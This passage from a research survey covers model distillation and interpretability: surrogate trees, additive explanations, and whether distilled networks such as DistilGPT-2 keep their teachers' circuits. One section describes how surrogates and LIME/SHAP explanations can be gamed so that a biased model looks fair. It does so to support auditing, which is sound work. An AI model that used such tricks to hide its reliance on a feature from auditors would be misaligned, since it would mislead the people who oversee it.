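
Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoided this shortage by generating new inputs and having the network label them. Their program, TREPAN, uses at least 1,000 inputs to choose each question in the tree. It draws each feature's value separately, at roughly the frequencies found in the training data, but every new input must fit the answers that lead to that point in the tree. A question can also take the form "do at least two of these three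 conditions hold?", which an ordinary tree needs several questions to express.

The table gives results in percent for four two-class tasks. Promoters are stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene starts. The last column follows from the others, because when two models disagree on a two-class example, exactly one of them is wrong.

| Task | Network accuracy | Ordinary tree accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Network's errors that TREPAN repeated |
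|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 90 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 40 |
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 58 |
| Voting records | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 83 |

Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so a harder test of a surrogate is whether it repeats the network's errors. The heart disease tree repeated most of its network's errors, but the promoter tree repeated fewer than half and agreed with the true labels more often than with its network.

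Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, built trees whose questions use the whole input at once. Question $i$ multiplies the input $x$ by learned weights $w_i$, adds a constant $b_i$, and sends the input to the right with probability

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\big)$$

where a larger $\beta$ makes the choice sharper. Each path ends in fixed probabilities for the classes, and the model uses those at the end of the most likely path. On handwritten digits, a tree with eight levels reached 94.45 percent accuracy when trained on the labels. It reached 96.76 percent when trained on a mixture of the labels and the outputs of a network that scored 99.21 percent.

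Frosst and Hinton report accuracy rather than fidelity, but the gap in accuracy sets a minimum on how often the tree and the network disagree. The network misclassified 0.79 percent of the digits and the tree 3.24 percent, so they disagreed on at least 2.45 percent. On a dataset of capital letters, the tree scored 81.0 percent and its teachers 95.9 percent, so they disagreed on at least 14.9 percent. Frosst and Hinton intended the tree to replace the network, and say that it "works in a completely different way". The tree is also only partly readable. In a small tree, one question is whether there is ink in the two places that would turn a 3 into an 8, but an explanation from the larger tree consists of eight questions, each based on a weighting of all 784 pixels.

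*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) describes an algorithm that uses a network's internal structure as well as its outputs to find a decision tree. It is faster than the best known methods that learn a tree from data or queries alone. Such a tree would also be more likely to explain the network faithfully, provided the network represents the tree's intermediate steps.

### Additive models

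An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, fitted such models to a network $F$ by minimising

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(F(x^t) - h_0 - \sum_i h_i(x_i^t)\Big)^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of training examples, $h_0$ is a constant and $h_i$ is the curve for feature $i$. For a classifier, $F$ is the logit. A reader can plot the curve for age and see how the network's output tends to change from the youngest patients to the oldest, which a single importance score can't show.

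Tan and colleagues tested whether the student's curves describe the teacher or just the data. They trained the teacher network on pneumonia records in which broad ranges replaced the exact values of blood oxygen and breathing rate. The student received only the exact values, yet its curves had steps at the boundaries of the ranges. A smooth relationship between breathing rate and risk would not produce those steps, so the student must have learned them from the teacher's outputs.

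Accuracy on the original task is a poor measure of how closely a student matches the network. On the pneumonia data, the additive student's typical error in reproducing the network's logit was 0.35, compared with 0.46 for a method based on Shapley values, yet the two predicted patients' actual outcomes about equally well.

An additive model can't represent interactions between features. Suppose a network outputs 1 only if a patient has both a fever and a cough, and all four combinations are equally common. The best additive fit starts at −0.25 and adds 0.5 for each symptom, so its outputs are −0.25 for no symptoms, 0.25 for one and 0.75 for both. The fit correctly shows that both symptoms matter, but it also gives each symptom an effect on its own, which the network doesn't. If the network instead outputs 1 when exactly one symptom is present, the best additive fit is 0.5 for every patient,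 as if the network ignored both symptoms.

A two-level tree represents both of these networks exactly, but trees represent sums inefficiently. If a network counts how many of ten yes-or-no features are present, a tree that splits on one feature at a time needs 1,024 leaves to reproduce every count, while an additive model needs ten simple curves. Tan and colleagues' additive models can also include terms for pairs or triples of features, though these are harder to plot and read. The form of the surrogate therefore partly determines what the network appears to do.

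### Agreement through a different feature

Even a surrogate of the right form can rely on the wrong feature. Suppose a lender's network approves applicants based only on whether they have savings (feature A), while the surrogate uses only whether they own a home (feature B). The table shows how many applicants fall into each group in the data used to fit the surrogate and in a later set where the two features are independent and balanced.

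| Applicants | Fitting data | Later data | Do the models agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings and home | 475 | 250 | Yes |
| Neither | 475 | 250 | Yes |
| Savings only | 25 | 250 | No |
| Home only | 25 | 250 | No |
| Fidelity | 95% | 50% | |

The surrogate does no better than chance on the later data. Its explanation was already false for the 950 applicants on whom the two models agreed, because the network never used home ownership to make its predictions.

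If the fitting procedure can use either feature, it will select savings, which gives a fidelity of 100 percent. It selects home ownership if savings is missing from the list of features, or if expressing savings would take more questions than the tree is allowed. TREPAN reduces this problem by drawing each feature separately when it invents inputs, which breaks the correlation and lowers the fidelity of a tree based on home ownership. However, this can also produce impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and the network's output for them may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones.

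Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a mistake of this kind affected a well-known analysis of COMPAS, a proprietary program used in US bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. A linear model could then misjudge the effect of age and attribute some of it to race, because the two are correlated. COMPAS may still depend on race, since its formula is secret, but ProPublica's surrogate couldn't settle the question.

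### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) measured how fidelity changes on systematically new inputs. The researchers simplified one part of a transformer and left the rest alone, instead of training a separate student. This should make high fidelity easier to achieve, since the simplified model shares almost all of the original's computation.

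Their first transformers learned to close brackets in strings such as "([]{})", with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. After training on 200,000 strings, the models had to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening ones. Some test strings used familiar patterns of opening and closing with different bracket types, some used new patterns, and some had deeper nesting. The original models were almost perfect on new patterns and about 75 percent accurate on deeper nesting.

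These transformers had two layers. The first appeared to compute how deeply nested each position was, and an attention head in the second used this depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified this head in three ways. Dimension reduction kept only the directions in which its queries and keys varied most across 1,000 training strings. Clustering grouped those queries and keys and replaced each query or key with the centre of the nearest group. One-hot attention, which requires no data, gave all the weight to the highest-scoring position.

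With only 4 of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model matched nearly all of the original's predictions on familiar patterns, but it often failed on new patterns where the original succeeded. A model simplified by clustering showed a similar gap, so someone studying either simplified model would underestimate how well the original generalises.

One-hot attention instead overestimated the original model's accuracy. It matched the original on familiar and new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. There, the original sometimes gave the most weight to the right bracket and still made a mistake, apparently because it spread too much of the remaining weight over other positions, which one-hot attention doesn't do. A simplified model can therefore match the original on one kind of unfamiliar input but not on another.

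The models with fewer dimensions seemed to retain whether a depth was odd or even but lose finer distinctions. With 8 dimensions, the simplified model did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often still succeeded. The training strings contained no such depths, so the data used to choose dimensions may have varied little along the directions that distinguish them. Including deeper strings might help, but a direction can matter for the answer even when the data varies little along it.

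Friedman and colleagues then trained larger transformers to predict the next character of Java functions, and reduced the dimensions of one attention head at a time. On characters that the original models predicted correctly, the simplified models agreed with them less often in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The gap was largest for names that had appeared earlier in the function. One head seems to copy such names. When the researchers reduced it from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated names was 75 percent for Java and as low as 61 percent for another language.

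They found no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues about which bracket comes next. In another task, which turns instructions into commands, there was no gap when a verb appeared in new combinations and a small gap on longer sequences. All these models were small. Each simplification changed only one component or head, whereas a surrogate that replaces the whole network can go wrong in more ways.

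### A different tree from the same teacher

Fitting a surrogate twice can give two different explanations of the same teacher. In *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) refitted three-level trees 100 times, using 1,000 newly generated inputs each time. The teachers were random forests (which combine the predictions of many trees) trained on two breast cancer datasets. Two surrogates counted as the same if they split on the same features at the same positions in the tree, even if the thresholds differed.

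The most common tree appeared in 44 of 100 runs on mammogram data, but in only 11 on measurements of cell nuclei. The two most common mammogram trees differed only in the age group tested in one of the last splits. The third most common, which appeared in 18 runs, split first on the tumour's margin instead of its shape. A doctor shown only one of these trees wouldn't know that the others were almost as good.

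Zhou and colleagues control this by generating more inputs. Let $d$ be the difference in average loss between the best tree and a rival, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference across inputs. Both the current sample of size $n$ and a fresh one are noisy, so the difference between their estimates has a variance of $2\sigma^2/n$. To keep the chance that the rival wins on a fresh sample below $\alpha$, the sample size must satisfy

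$$n > \frac{2 z_\alpha^2 \sigma^2}{d^2}$$

where $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5 percent chance. If $d = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, this requires about 4,900 inputs. If the trees are twice as close, it requires about 19,500. The full procedure adds up the chances for all rivals and enlarges the sample until the total falls below 5 percent or the sample reaches 100,000.

With this control, the most common tree appeared in 100 of 100 runs on the mammogram data and 94 on the cell data. The most common list of if-then rules appeared in 94 runs on the mammogram data, up from 21. Short formulas improved less, from 66 to 83.

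A stable surrogate can still be unfaithful. If home ownership is the only feature available in the lending example, every run will choose it. The control also holds the teacher fixed, so more synthetic inputs wouldn't show how much the teacher might change if it were trained on a different group of patients.

### Surrogates that hide a bias

Someone who wants to hide a model's use of a feature can exploit that feature's correlation with others. If the lender's network relied on race, the lender could leave race out of the surrogate, let a correlated feature such as postcode take its place, and truthfully report high fidelity.

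*How do I fool you?* (2019) describes an experiment with a black box that used race and gender. Domain experts saw either the black box or one of three surrogates, along with the surrogate's fidelity. Only 10 percent of those who saw the surrogate that included race and gender trusted the black box. Those who saw either of the surrogates without these features were very likely to trust it, although all three surrogates explained the same model.

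Explanations of single predictions can also be manipulated. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2022), in *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, cite Slack and colleagues, who made two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, produce innocent explanations of racist or sexist models. Both methods run the model on altered versions of an input, so a model that can detect these versions can treat them fairly and still discriminate against real people.

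An auditor who can run the black box can instead change only a person's recorded race and see whether the output changes. This test can reveal that the model uses race directly, but not that it discriminates through features correlated with race.

### Using the readable model outright

Rudin proposes using readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. A surrogate can't match the original everywhere, or the original would be unnecessary. If the two disagree 10 percent of the time, people don't know which explanations to trust, and they have to check two models for errors instead of one. Using a readable model to make the decision avoids both problems.

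Rudin also argues that this need not reduce accuracy. On tables of meaningful features, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. For example, three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predict whether someone will be arrested again as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information.

Wood-Doughty and colleagues reply that a surrogate doesn't have to be perfect, because people can measure its fidelity and check whether it agrees with the black box on the prediction they want explained. In the lending example, this check would flag the 50 applicants on whom the models disagree, but not the other 950, whose explanations are also wrong.

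Surrogates are easier to justify where no readable model is accurate enough. Wood-Doughty and colleagues studied one such task, assigning billing codes to hospital discharge summaries. They distilled each of three neural networks into linear models, one per code, which add up a weight for each word in the summary. The table compares these distilled models, or students, with linear models of the same kind trained directly on the true codes. F1 is pooled over all codes. TransICD and its student covered only the 50 most common codes, while the others covered 8,922.

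| Measure | DR-CAML | HAN | TransICD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's agreement with teacher, AUC | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.960 |
| Student's agreement with teacher, F1 | 0.416 | 0.454 | 0.592 |
| Directly trained model's agreement with teacher, F1 | 0.353 | 0.511 | 0.580 |
| Teacher on true codes, F1 | 0.536 | 0.390 | 0.640 |
| Student on true codes, F1 | 0.326 | 0.251 | 0.478 |

The high AUC is weak evidence for Wood-Doughty and colleagues' claim that the students are quite faithful. AUC measures how often a student ranks a code the teacher assigned above one the teacher didn't. If the teacher assigns 16 of the 8,922 codes to a summary, a student could rank 100 wrong codes above all 16 and still score 0.989. The students did much worse on F1, which depends on their yes-or-no decisions. For HAN, the linear model that had never seen the teacher's outputs matched the teacher's decisions better than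 the student did.

The results also give a reason not to replace these networks with their students, since F1 on the true codes would fall by 0.14 to 0.21. This doesn't refute Rudin, whose claim about accuracy mainly concerns tabular data with meaningful features, and a readable model that performs better on text may exist. Part of the loss came from how the researchers fitted the students. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans*, fitted linear students to a different teacher's logits. Those students reached an F1 of 0.460, compared with 0.586 for that teacher and 0.272 for linear models trained directly.

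Kim and colleagues then took 3,813 cases in which the student and a slightly retrained version of its teacher assigned the same code. From each, they extracted the passage with the largest word weights in the student and the passage with the largest attention weights in the retrained teacher. Professional coders found 62 percent of the attention passages informative, but only 9 percent of the student's. These ratings measure only plausibility, but the difference means that the two models' explanations pointed to different text in at least about half of the cases, even though the models agreed on the code. Two annotators without coding experience rated 80 percent of the attention passages and 57 percent of the student's as informative.

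## Whether a smaller network computes as its teacher does

Kim and colleagues' students were linear models, so they could hardly have worked the way their teacher did. Most distillation instead trains another neural network, often with the same kinds of layers but fewer of them. Researchers who have found how GPT-2 completes a sentence might therefore expect a smaller network trained to imitate it to do so the same way.

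A student may give the same outputs as its teacher, and it may compute them by the same mechanism. A method that explains the teacher faithfully, such as a heatmap, may also explain the student just as faithfully. Each of these needs its own test, because a student could inherit a weakened form of the mechanism and often answer differently, and a heatmap could accurately explain a student that works nothing like its teacher.

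### How often teacher and student agree

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured how often the teacher $t$ and the student $s$ rank the same class highest:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\Big\{\arg\max_j t_j(x_i) = \arg\max_j s_j(x_i)\Big\}$$

Two accurate models agree on many inputs even if neither was distilled from the other. If one is right on 75 percent of inputs and the other on 95 percent, they must agree on at least 70 percent. The researchers therefore also distilled students from a different teacher and checked how well those students agreed with the first teacher.

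A small network that learned handwritten digits from an identical teacher agreed with that teacher over 99 percent of the time. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the highest agreement was 86 percent, with a teacher that averaged five networks. Students of a different teacher often agreed with a given teacher nearly as well as its own students did, so much of the agreement came from general accuracy rather than anything particular to that teacher.

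Lack of capacity doesn't explain the shortfall, because agreement was also low when teacher and student had the same architecture. One such student matched its teacher on only 79 percent of its training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83 percent after 5,000. A perfect solution existed, namely the teacher's own weights, but training didn't find it. Stanton and colleagues then started the student part of the way there:

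$$\theta_{\text{start}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{random}}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or below, the student settled on a different and worse solution. At 0.375 it reached nearly 100 percent agreement with the teacher. Starting the student from the teacher's initial random weights did not affect agreement.

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, varied the amount of training data. For every distilled student, they trained a twin with the same architecture on the same examples, using the true labels instead of the teacher's outputs. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training images, the twin got 35 percent of test images right and the distilled student 61 percent. With all the images, the figures were 74 and 77 percent. Agreement with the teacher always stayed below 100 percent, but the more a distilled student's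 agreement exceeded its twin's, the larger its advantage in accuracy tended to be. Distillation therefore transfers something about the teacher's outputs, most visibly when training data is scarce.

They also compared what happens inside the networks, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For a set of inputs, this measure records how similar each pair of inputs looks to one network, does the same for the other network, and compares the two tables. With $K$ and $L$ for the tables after centring,

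$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KK)\,\mathrm{tr}(LL)}}$$

A CKA of 1 means that both networks represent the same inputs as similar, even if their neurons are in a different order. In image classifiers, distilled students resembled the teacher more than their twins did, particularly with little data. In language models, the twins often resembled the teacher more. When data was scarce, distillation improved the student's predictions but left its features less like the teacher's than those of a twin trained without the teacher's outputs. Although the twin and the teacher had both learned from real text, this result shows that matching the teacher's outputs more closely doesn't guarantee more similar features.

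### GPT-2's circuits in a network half as deep

CKA compares whole layers and can't show whether a particular mechanism survived. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, looked for one in GPT-2, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and in its student DistilGPT-2, with 6 layers and 82 million. Both had to continue a sequence of numbers scattered among other words, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". The score was the logit difference between the correct next number and the last number given:

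$$\Delta\ell = \log\frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{incorrect}}}$$

GPT-2 scored 6.12, which makes the correct number about 450 times as likely as the other. DistilGPT-2 scored 3.75, or about 43 times.

To find each circuit, the researchers went layer by layer, replacing the activation of each attention head and MLP with its average on corrupted prompts. A part stayed in the circuit if replacing it reduced the logit difference by at least 20 percent. Each circuit kept about 80 percent of its model's score when everything else was ablated. Ablating only the circuit lowered both models' scores to slightly below zero.

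Three important heads in GPT-2 had counterparts in DistilGPT-2. One picks out the numbers, another moves them to the end of the text, and a third, the successor head, finds the next number. Two of GPT-2's late MLPs seemed to have merged into one, whose activations resembled both (cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.69). Two components had no counterpart: a head that encodes the previous number at each point, and an MLP that pushed GPT-2 towards the error of repeating the last number. The student's successor head was more specialised than the teacher's. Its top five tokens included the correct next number in 97 percent of cases, against 87 percent for the teacher's. They included the last given number in only 4 percent of cases, against 59 percent for the teacher's.

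DistilGPT-2 seemed to depend much more on these heads. The table shows how much of the logit difference each model lost when the researchers ablated one of them. The last two columns convert the percentages back into logits.

| Head's function | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 | GPT-2, in logits | DistilGPT-2, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting numbers | 33% | 88% | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Moving numbers to the end | 42% | 73% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
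| Finding the successor | 35% | 78% | 2.1 | 2.9 |

The percentage drops are larger in the student partly because its starting score is lower. Measured in logits, removing the head that moves numbers lowers the score by almost the same amount in both models. The percentages are useful for judging whether the student will stop working, but they exaggerate how much more each head contributes in the student than in the teacher.

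### Distillation or size?

Haskins and Adams found the same pattern in two other pairs. On average, ablating one head or MLP lowered GPT-2's score by 3.1 percent and DistilGPT-2's by 12.2 percent. The drops were 6.3 and 16.9 percent for BERT and DistilBERT, and 0.8 and 2.2 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and Minitron, a student with half of Llama's layers.

Each of these students has half as many heads and MLPs as its teacher. If the same total effect were spread over half as many parts, the average effect per part would double without any change in how the network works. The observed increases are larger, between 2.6 and 4 times, though the GPT-2 student's lower starting score accounts for some of the increase beyond doubling. The Llama pair is better evidence of real fragility, because Minitron started with a slightly higher score than its teacher. But Minitron's makers removed half of Llama's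 layers before distilling it, so the pruning could be responsible.

Haskins and Adams omit the obvious comparison, a network of the student's size trained on the same text without a teacher. They attribute the fragility to the student having fewer parameters, which leaves less room for backup heads. If that is right, the undistilled network should be just as fragile, and distillation would not be the cause. The twins that Lanzillotta and colleagues trained are the right kind of control, but they compared outputs and features, not the effects of ablating individual heads.

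A second missing control concerns the mechanisms that survived. According to *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026), DistilGPT-2's makers started it with roughly every other layer of GPT-2, rather than random weights, and then trained it. In all three pairs of matching heads, the student's head also has the same number within its layer as the teacher's (4, 11 and 1). Heads have no natural order, so with 12 heads per layer, three such matches would happen by chance about once in 1,700 tries. The student probably kept these heads from its starting weights instead of relearning them from the teacher's outputs. This fits Stanton and colleagues' finding that a student imitates its teacher almost perfectly only when it starts close to the teacher's weights. A student trained from scratch might share much less with its teacher.

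### One circuit survives and another fails

Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared the same two models on two tasks whose circuits in GPT-2 were already known. In one, the model reads that something lasted "from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. GPT-2 put 0.855 of its probability on such numbers and DistilGPT-2 put 0.750. The most important head in GPT-2 is the successor head from the number sequences, and its counterpart in DistilGPT-2 is also the same as it was for those sequences. The two heads' attention patterns had an average correlation of 0.945.

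The other task was to complete sentences like the earlier one about John buying flowers for Mary. GPT-2 ranked the right name higher in 94.8 percent of cases, but DistilGPT-2 did so in only 35.2 percent. Guessing between the two names would give 50 percent, so the student was systematically favouring the wrong one. The researchers suggest that it may favour names that have occurred twice, though they didn't test this.

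They then searched DistilGPT-2 for heads that might have taken over copying the right name. Some heads' attention patterns correlated with those of GPT-2's late copying heads at 0.44 to 0.78, but none of these heads attended more to the right name than to the wrong one. An attention pattern can therefore mostly match another while lacking the small part that performs the function.

Depth does not readily explain why the student largely kept the year ability but lost more of the name ability. Both circuits are mostly in GPT-2's upper half, with 19 of 26 heads there in the name circuit and four of six in the year circuit. The researchers conclude that some circuits compress more easily than others, but two circuits in one student are too few to show what makes a circuit compressible.

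### A score for internal alignment

Comparing circuits by hand takes a long time, so Haskins and Adams also propose an automatic score. They measure the influence of every head and MLP by ablating it, and divide by the largest influence in that model. They then match each part of the teacher with the student's most similar part, which gives $n$ pairs. With $s_k$ for the similarity of the activations in pair $k$, and $t_k$ and $u_k$ for the influence of its teacher part and its student part, the alignment score is

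$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k\,\big(1-|t_k-u_k|\big)$$

A pair with a similarity of 0.9 and influences of 0.8 and 0.3 contributes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The table gives scores for three tasks, along with both models' logit differences. A negative logit difference means the model gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one.

| Task and pair | Teacher | Student | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
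| Number sequences, GPT-2 | 6.1 | 3.9 | 0.945 |
| Number sequences, BERT | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.887 |
| Number words, GPT-2 | 3.9 | −1.7 | 0.940 |
| Number words, BERT | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0.841 |
| Names, GPT-2 | 3.2 | −0.5 | 0.918 |
| Names, BERT | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.880 |

On number sequences, the performance gap between teacher and student is smaller for BERT than for GPT-2, but alignment is also lower. The researchers take this as evidence that similar performance doesn't imply similar computation, and they are right about that general point. The table also shows a weakness in the alignment score. DistilGPT-2 fails on number words and names, yet its alignment on both tasks is higher than DistilBERT's on names, a task DistilBERT can do.

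The formula makes such results likely, because it counts every part equally and most parts matter little to any one task. GPT-2 has 156 heads and MLPs. Suppose 150 of them have no influence on the task and match student parts that also have none, with a similarity of 0.95. The other six have the maximum influence, but their matches in the student have none. The score would be 150 × 0.95 / 156, or 0.91, although the student has no working equivalent of the six parts that matter. Weighting the pairs by influence would make the score more informative. The unweighted score does fall when the researchers add noise to the student's activations, and it is only 0.77 for GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which aren't teacher and student. So it detects broad differences, but a high value can't show that a circuit has survived.

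### Training the student's heatmaps to match

Ordinary distillation already brings heatmaps somewhat closer. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2023), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, found that a distilled student's heatmaps resembled its teacher's more than those of an independently trained model did. Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, reward the resemblance directly. If $E(T)$ and $E(S)$ are the teacher's and student's maps for the class that the teacher predicts, they minimise

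$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{distillation}} + \lambda\,\big(1-\cos(E(T),E(S))\big)$$

For ordinary image classifiers, the maps came from GradCAM, which combines a network's late activations with the gradients of the predicted class. With 50 training images per class on ImageNet, the added term raised agreement between teacher and student from 55.5 to 61.7 percent. With the full training set, agreement rose only from 81.2 to 81.6 percent.

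A harder test used photographs of landbirds and waterbirds in which the background predicted the type of bird during training. The teacher had been trained to use the bird itself. On test photographs with the backgrounds swapped, the added term raised agreement with the teacher from 55–59 percent to 64–69 percent across four kinds of student. Their accuracy rose from 20–28 percent to 32–38 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so even the students trained with the added term still mostly followed the background. The teacher was not very reliable here either, since these figures imply that it classified at most 65 percent of the photographs correctly.

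The researchers also tested whether students inherit a property of the teacher's maps. They used two teachers, one trained to keep its map's weight inside the box people drew around an object, and one trained to make its map overlap with the whole box.

| | Weight inside the box | Overlap with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 75.7 | 49.7 |
| Student trained without a teacher | 50.0 | 29.0 |
| Student, ordinary distillation | 60.1 | 35.7 |
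| Student, with matching maps | 71.1 | 45.7 |

Ordinary distillation closed between 30 and 40 percent of the gap to the teacher, and matching the maps closed about 80 percent.

The earlier method XDistillation transfers explanations less directly. In *Learning Interpretation with Explainable Knowledge Distillation*, Alharbi, Vu and Thai (2021) use SHAP to compute the teacher's explanation map for each image, then sum its values within about 19 patches. They train an autoencoder to predict this simplified map from the image, minimising the absolute error, and then freeze it. The student receives the predicted map alongside its own features and learns from the teacher's outputs as usual, but the loss does not require the student's own map to match the teacher's.

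The gains were small. The researchers counted how often important patches had the same sign in both models' maps. Compared with ordinary distillation, the figure rose from 68.3 to 70.5 percent for SHAP, from 56.1 to 62 percent for GradCAM, and from 50.1 to 54.4 percent for LIME. The gains for GradCAM and LIME are reassuring because the autoencoder had learned only from SHAP. However, the extra component made the student 27 percent larger, and a larger student might have matched its teacher better without any maps.

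A student can match its teacher's maps and still compute differently, because a map contains much less information than the computation behind it. Suppose the teacher computes $x_1x_2$ and the student computes $x_1+x_2-1$. At $x_1=x_2=1$, both output 1 and have a gradient of 1 for each input, so their gradient maps are identical. At $x_1=x_2=2$, the teacher outputs 4 and the student outputs 3.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues give a real example. They distilled a convolutional network into a vision transformer. Ordinarily the transformer's maps change when the image moves by a few pixels and recover when it has moved by 16, the width of the transformer's input patches. After training on the teacher's maps, the pattern repeated every 4 pixels, as in the teacher. The student still processed 16-pixel-wide patches with attention, so its maps had come to resemble those of a network with a very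 different design. In another version, the researchers computed each teacher map once and moved it along with the image. The student's maps then followed the image almost exactly, which the teacher's own maps don't do.

A matching map also doesn't answer the third question, whether the map is faithful to the student. Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put little attention on certain words while still using them, and a loss on heatmaps could accidentally have a similar effect. The swapped backgrounds are useful here because they test behaviour rather than how the map looks. A more direct check is to hide the highlighted regions and see whether the student's answer changes. Alharbi and colleagues did something close to this, covering one region at a time and mapping the effect on the predicted class. They then asked 30 people which two of three models had the most similar maps, and 18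 chose the teacher and the XDistillation student. That again measures resemblance, and only on images that the models classified correctly.

### Training chosen heads to match

*Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) applies the extra loss to the mechanism itself. The teacher was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the students had 1 billion and 3 billion. One task was to remember which box holds which object, and the other was to work out what a character believes after someone moves an object without the character seeing. For both tasks, the researchers first identified the heads that mattered.

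They pair heads by the effect of ablating them. For a student head $h_s$ and a teacher head $h_t$, they define the effects as

$$\Delta P_s = P_s - P_s(\text{without } h_s), \qquad \Delta P_t = P_s - P_t(\text{without } h_t)$$

and choose the teacher head for which $|\Delta P_s-\Delta P_t|$ is smallest. Both definitions start from the student's accuracy $P_s$, so it cancels. The rule simply pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models with similar accuracy. If the student scores 0.72 and the teacher 0.85, a student head that does nothing pairs with a teacher head that is worth 0.13. Heads with the same effect on accuracy may also do quite different jobs. The researchers call the rule a heuristic.

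Training then updates only the chosen student heads, using the ordinary loss plus $\lambda(1-\text{CKA})$ for each pair. The table shows accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter student.

| Training | Objects in boxes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Teacher's answers, all parameters | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's answers, chosen heads only | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Same, with whole layers aligned | 0.79 | 0.63 |
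| Same, with randomly paired heads aligned | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Same, with matched heads aligned | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Teacher | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Training on random pairs left the student worse than it was before training, so the pairing rule, though rough, captures something useful. On beliefs, however, the rule was only slightly better than aligning whole layers.

Better accuracy doesn't show that the student adopted the teacher's mechanism, and Wadhwa and colleagues tested this separately on the student with 1 billion parameters. CKA between paired heads rose from 0.37 to 0.71, compared with 0.41 after training on answers alone. This rise was expected, because the training maximises CKA. Two other measures are more informative because they aren't part of the loss. In the teacher, certain heads attend to the object in the box that the question asks about. The attention of their student counterparts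 to that object rose from 0.37 to 0.56, compared with 0.44 after training on answers alone. The researchers also ranked the heads in each model by how much they affect the answer. The correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.18 to 0.55, compared with 0.27 after training on answers alone.

These results are the best evidence here that distillation can transfer part of a mechanism. But a correlation of 0.55 still leaves large differences, and the ranking covers only the first stage of the circuit. The method also needs access to the teacher's internals, a circuit that someone has already found, and a student that can already do the task a little. Wadhwa and colleagues recommend ordinary distillation to anyone who only wants a capable small model.

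### Reporting what a student has lost

Most people who distil a model never look for such differences. In April 2026, Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argued that they should. Wang's target is what he calls the retention assumption. If $m$ is the headline score and $c$ is some other ability that matters in use, the assumption is that

$$m(S)\approx m(T) \;\Rightarrow\; c(S)\approx c(T)$$

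A student can match its teacher's accuracy but differ in other ways that matter. A teacher might be right on 60 percent of ambiguous cases and report a confidence of 0.6, while a student that is right equally often reports 0.95, which would mislead users about how often it is wrong. Wang collects evidence of similar losses in robustness, privacy, source citation and the faithfulness of written reasoning. In one study of models for code, students' performance under attack fell by up to 285 percent more than their teachers'.

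Wang proposes that papers include a short Distillation Loss Statement. It would name the student's intended use, the abilities that matter for that use beyond the main score, the difficult inputs used to test them, and the losses that researchers found, accepted or didn't measure. A statement for DistilGPT-2 could report that it still compares years fairly well but tends to pick the wrong name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. Its perplexity on simple stories is 17.6 against GPT-2's 11.5, which shows that it predicts text less well but not which ability has failed.

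It is fair to object that such testing is burdensome, and Wang accepts that a narrow, low-risk tool needs only a brief statement. He sets no general limits on acceptable loss, since a gap that is harmless in a toy classifier might be dangerous in a medical assistant. Some differences are even improvements, as with the MLP that pushed GPT-2 towards repeating the last number.

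## Distilled reasoning and the use of evidence

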